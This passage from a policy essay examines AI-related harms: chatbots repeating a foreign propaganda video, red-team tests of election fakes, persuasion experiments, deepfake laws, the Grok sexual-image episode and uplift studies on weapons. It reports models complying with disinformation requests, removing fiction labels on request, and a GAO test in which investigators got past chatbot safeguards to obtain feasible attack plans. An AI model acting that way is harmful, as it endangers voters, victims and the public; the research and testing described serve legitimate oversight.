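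Brandt attributes this to a "data void", a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. Storm-1516 put its story online, and the tools picked it up before any newspaper had time to publish a rebuttal. She argues that AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as make it, since a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a stranger's post. She doubts that the group was deliberately targeting chatbots. We can't tell from NewsGuard's test how many Texans asked about Talarico that morning, and it may have been very few.

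Google and Microsoft had both announced midterm safeguards in September, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information changes quickly and can be incomplete. Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when a claim has little support, which they can do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Chatbots did better than ordinary web search in that experiment, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Product design therefore seems to matter a great deal.

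### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested AI tools more thoroughly between February and August 2026. Its researchers drew on the profiles and posts of real election deniers, posed as people who sympathised with them, and put false claims to six chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass fraud, voting by noncitizens and similar subjects. All six rejected every conspiracy theory, even after repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that he had expected the chatbots to give way under pressure because they tend to agree with the user.

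The details were less reliable. Half of the answers had a factual error, a broken link or a misleading citation. About a third had a factual error, about a third had a citation problem, and roughly one in six had both. In an example from *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

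The theories were also old, so models could draw on many published rebuttals. Norden expects most future rumours to repeat the same themes. The Talarico video did not fit those themes, and the tools that repeated it had no rebuttal to draw on.

In the second part of the study, the researchers tried to make false evidence. All the chatbots gave general advice on making it convincing. When asked for a hundred prompts for image generators, most refused, but Grok complied, replying that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Every image, video or audio tool the researchers tested produced some convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

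Some tools complied only partly with requests. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but another company's tool put them back. One version of ChatGPT kept labelling a forged memo as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request.

Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were genuine. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves, and some invented events that the pictures supposedly showed. A California law in force since August requires large developers to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a follow-up test which found that most chatbots do not look for these labels. Norden says that only Gemini did, and that its answers improved.

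The team repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement at only one of six companies, OpenAI. ChatGPT now refused requests for fake evidence of fraud or answered them with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled. The title overstates these results, in which two tools had become easier to misuse and one harder.

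OpenAI's change may be the most useful finding for a court. A developer that says it could not have prevented realistic election fakes would have to explain why a competitor managed to do so within months. However, the tests cannot show how often people make such fakes, because the researchers set out to make them.

### The sceptics' case

In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected that year from around the world. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to read the news so that the government could not identify and punish the people behind it. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, by hiring an actor or someone skilled with photo-editing software, and found that the cost was modest, often no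 more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that the supply of lies was not the main problem, since people who already want to believe something will accept a crude fake or a real picture with a false caption.

Meta reported that generative AI had given covert operations only incremental gains, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). The Munich Security Conference judged that AI disinformation had a negligible effect on the 2024 elections. It credited new laws, companies' own rules, voters' habits and the technology's shortcomings, but warned that the risk would probably grow. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that alarm about AI could itself reduce people's trust in elections.

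Some of these reasons have weakened since. Norden says the text in fake documents might have given them away a couple of years ago, but it is now very convincing. He estimates that about half of Americans use chatbots. The companies' promises also look less firm. Many companies signed an accord at the Munich conference in 2024 to protect that year's elections, but Norden says the accord's website seems to have disappeared.

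But the argument that lies are easy to produce without AI still applies. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that NewsGuard had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October 2026, and that they appeared 432 times across 12 platforms. NewsGuard did not say that all of them involved AI. Storm-1516 also made its accusation against Walz before the newest models existed, so its method did not depend on them, whether or not it worked.

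### What the persuasion experiments found

Two studies published in December 2025 are the strongest evidence against the sceptics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions roughly 40% more than reading a short message the model had written. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

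A model's size and its use of personal data mattered less than many people had feared. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it well raised it by up to 27%. Both worked mostly by getting the model to offer more facts. Combining the most effective methods moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had initially disagreed.

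The same methods made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that about 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive setting, compared with 16% otherwise. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones, so this does not prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. But a campaign that tunes a model only for persuasion will probably spread falsehoods without asking for them, which makes misuse harder to distinguish from malfunction.

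In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

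### Why an experiment is not an election

These effects are larger than those of most political ads, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation. Most voters at home will never start one, and those who do can leave at any time. The opposing campaign can also use a model. People change their opinions on an unfamiliar policy more easily than their choice of president, which may explain why the American effects were so much smaller.

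Field experiments give another reason for caution. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 of them, which tested campaign contact such as canvassing and leaflets in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero.

If one conversation in a hundred switches a vote and the effect lasts until polling day, a candidate who is 100,000 votes behind would need about five million conversations with people who would otherwise have voted for the opponent. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so about 50,000 switches would close it. Seven invented journalists could not hold that many conversations, but a company whose chatbot most of the country already uses could.

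The experiments also did not test fake videos. A chatbot argues with a voter for several minutes, whereas a false accusation works, if at all, by reaching many people just before they vote. The Talarico video had 850,000 viewers, but it is not known how many were Texans or how many believed it. Like the counts of ads, articles and false claims, that figure measures exposure, not whether anyone changed their vote.

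Disinformation can also do harm without changing an election's result. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans are losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and that AI is making this worse. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In Brennan Center surveys, about 30% of election officials consistently report threats, abuse or harassment, which Norden connects with false theories about elections. These officials are identifiable victims, but most of the theories are older than generative AI, so nobody can say how much of the harm to attribute to the models.

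### Connecting a lie to a model

Even if a court accepted that one fake had done serious damage, it would have to find out which model made it. The people behind Storm-1516 are unlikely to disclose this, and if they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer has a record of the request. If one company's tool made most of an image and another's added the incriminating detail, as in the Brennan Center's test with the ballots, each company can say that its contribution was harmless.

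AI may also have contributed less than it seems. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, and described them in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI's models had not generated the content on the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked had been copied from elsewhere online.

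A developer's best defence is usually that the people spreading disinformation could have done so without its model. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates support this defence for a single fake image. They support it less well for the Iranian operation, since The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI itself credited AI with giving the operators greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability. Seven human writers with good English could have done the same work, but Iran would have had to find and pay them.

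Companies that host models can, however, see evidence of misuse that nobody else can. The operators in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to require companies that host models to monitor them for misuse. But OpenAI's reports are its own account of the operations it caught, and outsiders can't use them to estimate how many it missed.

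The answers about Talarico are much easier to trace. Google and Microsoft ran the tools, and their models composed the answers. Storm-1516 supplied the original lie, but the companies cannot blame users who asked honest questions and got false replies. The case for holding a company responsible is stronger when its model repeats disinformation to a voter than when somebody uses the model to create it. Talarico could sue for defamation, with the difficulties that public figures face, but a voter misled by the answer would have no obvious claim.

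### Laws against election deepfakes

In the United States, many false political statements are legal. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protected a man who lied about winning a military medal. False statements lose protection when they amount to wrongs such as fraud or defamation, and the Court has indicated that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote. But judges are very reluctant to let the government decide which statements about a candidate are true. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot measures.

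States have tried to write narrower laws for deepfakes, and by late 2025 more than half had one. The R Street Institute's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Elections* notes that it is uncertain whether such laws are constitutional or would have much effect. The laws in California and Minnesota have been the most prominent tests.

The first of two laws that California passed in 2024 let candidates, officials and others sue people who maliciously distributed deceptive AI-made material about an election. It allowed parody only with a label as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, complained that the label would fill his screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes posed a real risk, but found that the law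 restricted far too much satire and criticism when the usual remedy was for others to respond.

The second law required large platforms to remove or label such material. Mendez ruled that Section 230 barred the law, but a developer whose own model had generated the material would find it harder to rely on that ruling.

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the subject's consent and with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, together with a state legislator, Mary Franson. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it, but she did not decide whether it was constitutional. She found that the law probably did not apply to Kohls's videos, because he labelled them as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. She also excluded a statement from Minnesota's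 expert on misinformation, because he had used ChatGPT to help draft it and it cited articles that did not exist. X separately challenged the law that April.

These laws applied to the people who distribute a fake and the platforms that carry it, not to the developers of general models. A law requiring developers to block realistic fakes of candidates would face much the same objection as California's, because it would also block satirists like Kohls. Such a law would have a better chance if courts adopted Salib's view that model output is not itself protected speech, though Kohls could still argue that he was using the model to speak.

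Developers can restrict election content more than governments can, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not companies. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using the company's products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, whether or not they are true. Campaigns may still use them for translation, planning and everyday writing. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on lies because OpenAI doesn't have to judge what is true, but it also prevents honest campaigns from using the technology in a way the law would protect.

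Governments have had more success with laws that do not depend on whether a message is true. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording, which its maker said took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false telephone number, and the company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million for failing to check the number. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate.

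Rules of this kind work against an American consultant who can be identified and located. Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Congress could outlaw Storm-1516's lies without the First Amendment difficulties California faced, but enforcing the law would require finding the people responsible and bringing them to court.

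## Sexual images of real people, and whether the fault lies in use or design

A woman whose colleague forges a nude image of her can show that it hurt her without proving that it changed a vote or that anyone believed it. She may also find it easier to learn which model made it. When people used xAI's Grok to digitally undress strangers in photos in the first days of 2026, the chatbot posted the results on X under its own name. Elon Musk controlled the companies that trained the model, built the image editor and ran the network, so they could not blame an outside firm for the design, and they blamed the users instead.

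### Three kinds of sexual image

In most Western countries, adults may make and view sexual images of imaginary adults, or of real adults who consent. Blocking this material is therefore a business decision, and developers differ on it. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes a January post in which Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as R-rated films do.

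An image of a real adult who has not consented may look exactly like an image of one who has, and Narayanan and Kapoor came to accept that a model can't distinguish the two. But the company that builds the product can refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, though this would limit people who want to edit pictures of themselves, or it can ask for proof that the person agreed.

Consent makes no difference when the image shows a child. Most countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, and US law covers altered photographs of real children as well as realistic AI images, though American courts have given some constitutional protection to images in which no real child appears. These laws can hinder safety testing, because a tester who gets a model to make such an image may have committed a crime. When the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems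 that make this material, they allowed for red-teaming where national law permits it.

### Grok's image editor

X gave its users the editing feature on 29 December 2025. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, it let them alter photographs of real people, such as by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual positions. X supplied both the photographs and the audience, which someone using a separate image generator to harass a woman would have to find. Popular AI describes how a stranger could take a picture from somebody's post, sexualise it and share the result on the same network. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, said in a video quoted in DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) that Grok had undressed her too.

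Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, recalls that Musk laughed at the images at first, and that he praised X's user growth while they were spreading. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, although Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people.

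The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, from which the centre estimated a total of 3,002,712. The centre also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 in total.

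Chance affects such an estimate very little. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* images is sexualised, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children depends on far fewer images, so its range is wider in proportion, from about 19,000 to 28,000. These margins leave out any mistakes the AI made in sorting the images.

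More importantly, the centre counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not examine the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. Euronews (2026) wrote that Grok had generated millions of non-consensual, sexually explicit images, a stronger claim than the sample supports.

A second count gave a similar result. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January, and another to identify which images were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper put the total at 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, which heise online's *Analyses* describes as a conservative reading of the results. The centre's figure for women was almost two million over 11 days.

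### The regulators' response

Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists investigations by the European Commission, Britain's privacy and communications regulators, and Ireland's data protection authority. The Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that officials want to know whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features to its network and sent them a report on those risks before the launch. The Commission could therefore find X at fault for how it prepared the launch without deciding who was to blame for any particular image.

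The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It already fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the same law's transparency rules. The Grok investigation, which began on 26 January 2026, has no set deadline. DW cites a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the office of the Commission's president delayed its start during a tariff dispute with the United States. Some of the experts DW interviewed doubted how far the Commission would go.

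Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines, so the Commission could use it when X built Grok into its network but might not be able to use it against a separate nudification app.

### Two accounts of the same images

Musk wrote in January that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses to make anything illegal. In July xAI sued a user. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported that the man had used Grok to make sexual images of adults and children.

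On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's sexual deepfakes. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. X's safety team replied the same day that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that the authorities should prosecute them. The table compares the two accounts with what is known.

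| Question | Musk's companies | Virginia and Oregon | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was at fault? | Users who broke the rules | Companies that released an unsafe tool | Users asked for the images and Grok made them |
| Why didn't the safeguards work? | Users deliberately got around them | The companies chose weak ones to attract users | About 65% of sampled images were sexualised, but the companies' motive is unproven |
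| How did the companies respond? | They acted promptly | They failed to stop the images spreading | They limited the feature to paying users after 11 days and restricted undressing after 16 |
| What did they tell the public? | That their rules forbid such images | Misleading assurances about safety | The rules exist, but the courts have not decided whether the assurances were misleading |

Grok makes images only when prompted, as Musk says, but so does every other image generator, and a product's designers decide which requests it will carry out. The company's account of determined rule-breakers is also hard to reconcile with a sample in which nearly two thirds of the images were sexualised, since few people would go to much trouble for a picture of someone in a bikini. That account is more plausible for the explicit images, which the centre did not count separately.

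The changes in January suggest that better safeguards were feasible. If the companies deny this, an American court may admit the changes as evidence that such safeguards were feasible, but not as evidence that the companies were negligent.

The states' claim about motive needs more evidence. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users make explicit images of people without their consent. AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports another allegation, about a setting for adult content. Such a setting is lawful if it shows only imaginary or consenting adults, so offering one does not prove that anyone wanted Grok to undress real people. But a company that offers one has more reason to check who is in the picture. Internal messages from December 2025 would show much better what the companies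 intended.

### What the states have to prove

Both states are suing under consumer protection laws rather than for negligence. They argue that the companies' assurances misled people who used Grok or posted photographs on X. This approach has an advantage under Section 230 because the assurances are the companies' own words, but a developer could avoid such a claim by making no assurances.

Oregon goes further and argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, regardless of what the companies had said about it. To agree, a court would have to judge the design directly.

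Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission and unfair tactic separately. At Oregon's maximum, ten violations would cost $250,000 and 10,000 would cost $250 million, so the total could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the cap. Both states also want the courts to order the companies to stop the conduct, which might force them to change the product. Popular AI noted on 2 December that the allegations in both cases were unresolved.

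### Victims and users in court

Some victims have also sued. Harrison Dupré describes a case three Tennessee teenagers brought against xAI. According to their complaint, abusers turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs into sexual images and spread them online. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok kept making sexual images of her after she complained. These claims, like the states', are still allegations.

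xAI responded to St. Clair by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. On a social network the victim is often a user too, so she may have agreed to terms about where she can sue.

xAI's own suit against a user fits its view that users are responsible. But that view depends on investigators being able to find them, and here the company's record is poor. American companies send reports of child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the center, xAI almost always left out key information, which made more than 90% of its reports useless.

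### The European ban

The Grok images helped persuade European legislators to write a rule about design, a ban that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 as part of a wider package. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Michael McNamara, who helped lead the work, argued that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, whereas the ban would stop such images at source (quoted in Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

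Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out the wording, under which a provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

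- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

The first situation covers an app that its maker advertises for undressing people. The second covers general image generators, even if no one at the company wants the images. It combines two ideas from negligence law, foreseeable harm and reasonable precautions. If thousands of people were using an image editor to undress strangers, the outcome would clearly be foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider would then have to defend its safeguards.

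Providers may still develop models that can make nudes. If they intend a system to make intimate images of real people, the law requires it to have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. This requirement addresses the objection that a model cannot recognise consent, because the provider must ask for it.

The ban does not cover cartoons, nudes of people nobody can identify, or realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. It would therefore exclude many of the bikini images that Grok made and an unknown share of the three million images in the centre's estimate.

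It is also unclear whether the ban covers private users. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but the wording refers to deployers, a term that excludes private individuals. A teenager who forges a nude of a classmate at home therefore probably falls under national criminal law, which the ban leaves in place.

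### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million would owe at most €140,000. The fine is therefore a much weaker threat to small firms, which make many of the nudification apps, though the authorities can also order them to withdraw a product.

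National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. The Commission has the powers of a market authority where an AI system forms part of a very large platform, as Grok does on X.

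On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their services and what they had done about it. If a small developer abroad ignores a fine, removing its app from the two main stores may do more good.

The EU's labelling rules for AI-made content took full effect the same day, but they help little here, because a woman may find a fake nude of herself humiliating even when it is labelled as fake.

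### How much prevention is enough

A provider has to guess what "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are, and a wrong guess could cost it 7% of its turnover. The ban requires safeguards that reliably prevent the forbidden images. But its recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, accept state-of-the-art safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If people ask a generator for 100,000 such images a day and its filter stops 99.9% of them, it still makes 100 a day. A regulator could call that a large reduction or a failure to prevent the images reliably.

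The Commission's draft guidelines are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore had to comply before they could read the final version. The recitals give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts, but they don't specify how well any of them must work.

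A cautious company might respond by blocking all nudity, including pictures that the law allows. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April 2026 brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban but wanted legislators to make sure it did not apply to legitimate uses. The final text partly addresses this concern. For example, it allows medical images and virtual fitting rooms, but any system that exposes intimate parts must have the person's consent, except for patients who cannot give it.

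Companies can reasonably complain that a rule is vague in borderline cases, but that is a poor defence for a product with hardly any safeguards. Negligence law has always required companies to act reasonably without specifying exactly how. A fixed technical standard would be easier to follow but would soon be out of date, whereas a rule tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as the best companies improve. A large fine for an honest mistake about an unclear rule seems unfair, so regulators could order a correction first and save the largest fines for companies that ignore it.

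### The Take It Down Act

The main American law on these images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, applies after an image has been made. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a convincing forgery. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

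A man who makes a fake nude image of a colleague and shows it to nobody does not break this law, and the law does not require the model's developer to prevent this. To have a published image removed, the victim has to find it and report it. This is a serious limitation when a tool can produce images quickly. Engadget put Grok's output at about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would make about 547,000 more in the 48 hours allowed for removing the first.

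The Act also assumes that a person publishes the image. If a user asks for one in a public reply and Grok posts it, a court may have to decide whether the user, the company or both published it. The Act covers only nudity and sexual activity, so, much like the European ban, it leaves out bikini images.

One advantage of acting on publication is that a prosecutor can examine one image, one victim and one publisher without assessing how a model works. It also leaves lawful users of the same model unaffected, so the criminal part of the Act raises fewer problems of free expression than a rule about tools would. The removal duty is more controversial. Digital rights groups warned that platforms would take down lawful pictures rather than investigate each request within two days, especially because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

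The two approaches can work together. Europe's ban gives developers a reason to prevent such images, and a removal rule helps when developers fail to do so or are beyond the reach of the law.

### How many images there are, and which models make them

Child-protection bodies count different things, so their totals cannot be combined. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed about two thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes in the previous year.

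The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which found abuse images in material it had collected to train AI. The increase is therefore poor evidence of how many new images people made.

The figures for adults are less reliable. Kitson repeats an estimate that up to 95% of deepfakes online are pornography made without consent, and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. Nobody has a complete list of deepfakes to sample from, so the 95% figure deserves little confidence, though other studies also find that most victims are women. Euronews reports 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps. That number appears to come from a count of about 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores, including some with other uses, and downloads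 do not show how people used the apps.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of such images that comes from openly available models. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in 2023 that offenders favoured open image models, which they could run on their own computers and fine-tune on photographs of a particular child. But it is often impossible to tell from a finished image which model made it. Company reports probably understate the share from open models, because nobody monitors models run on private computers.

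Better safeguards on Grok would protect people from its casual users more than from determined offenders, who can switch to an open model. That doesn't excuse a weak design, because most people willing to type a request on X would probably not have installed and adapted a model at home.

The European ban also covers systems built on open models, but which corrections count as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system. A developer can't correct weights that people have already downloaded, so its most useful precautions are those it takes before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data.

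## Bomb-making instructions and what a model adds to public information

Unlike a forged sexual image, which doesn't exist until someone asks a model to make it, bomb-making instructions have been in print for generations, and many are now online. If an attacker consulted a chatbot, its developer can therefore argue that the attacker learned nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere. The strength of this defense depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm compared with other available means.

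### How researchers measure uplift

The best way to measure what a model adds is a randomised trial. Researchers give novices the same task and the same internet access, and let a random subset also use a model. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the model and *p*₀ the rate without it, the uplift is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Experts can also read a model's answers and judge how dangerous they look, but that doesn't show what a novice could have done with only a search engine.

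Because nobody can safely ask volunteers to build bombs, the best trials are in biology, where novices can practise relevant skills on harmless materials. The early results were reassuring. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students in which GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by less than one point out of ten, a difference that chance could explain. Models have improved so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

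Two trials published in February 2026 had more mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and programming tasks done at a computer. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but this seems to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy with models was between three and four times as high. On one virology test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Novices using models often scored close to or above human experts.

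*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether models help novices with real laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble a demanding virology procedure. They had no human guidance or written protocols. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the procedure's core tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 included no benefit.

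The models helped novices much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. But those models dated from mid-2025, and in June 2026 OpenAI found that one of its models could meaningfully help novices with biological threats, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed.

It is hard to say how far these results carry over to explosives. Virology takes long practice, which written advice can only partly replace, whereas amateurs have long built crude bombs from printed instructions. A group with only the internet would therefore probably do better with explosives than with virology, leaving a model less to add. But because bomb-making needs less practical skill, better advice is also more likely to lead to a more damaging attack. The biology trials can't show which of these opposing effects is larger.

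### How a model can help without new facts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests in spring 2026 on the four most used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible plans, including targets and timing, in less than 12 hours each. The chatbots combined existing information into these plans, a task GAO would have expected to take weeks or months.

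The investigators triggered the safeguards in every case and had some accounts suspended, but they got past both obstacles with common techniques. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO's summary does not identify which chatbot produced which plan, and that the companies generally promised to keep improving safety. One plan from each chatbot can't show how often such an attempt would succeed, and a GAO investigator with access to experts may be more persistent than most attackers. The saving of weeks or months also wasn't measured in a randomised trial.

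A model can still help by organising known facts. Someone who collects pages from the internet has to work out which are reliable, which belong together and what is missing. A model can do much of that sorting and answer follow-up questions. Unlike a book, it can also correct a reader's mistakes after a failed first attempt.

Some evidence of this comes from people who already had weapons. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, summarises a Cambridge University project that interviewed militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactics. They already had such devices, so they plainly didn't need a chatbot to explain roughly how bombs work. Militants may exaggerate, however,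 and the interviews don't measure how much the advice achieved.

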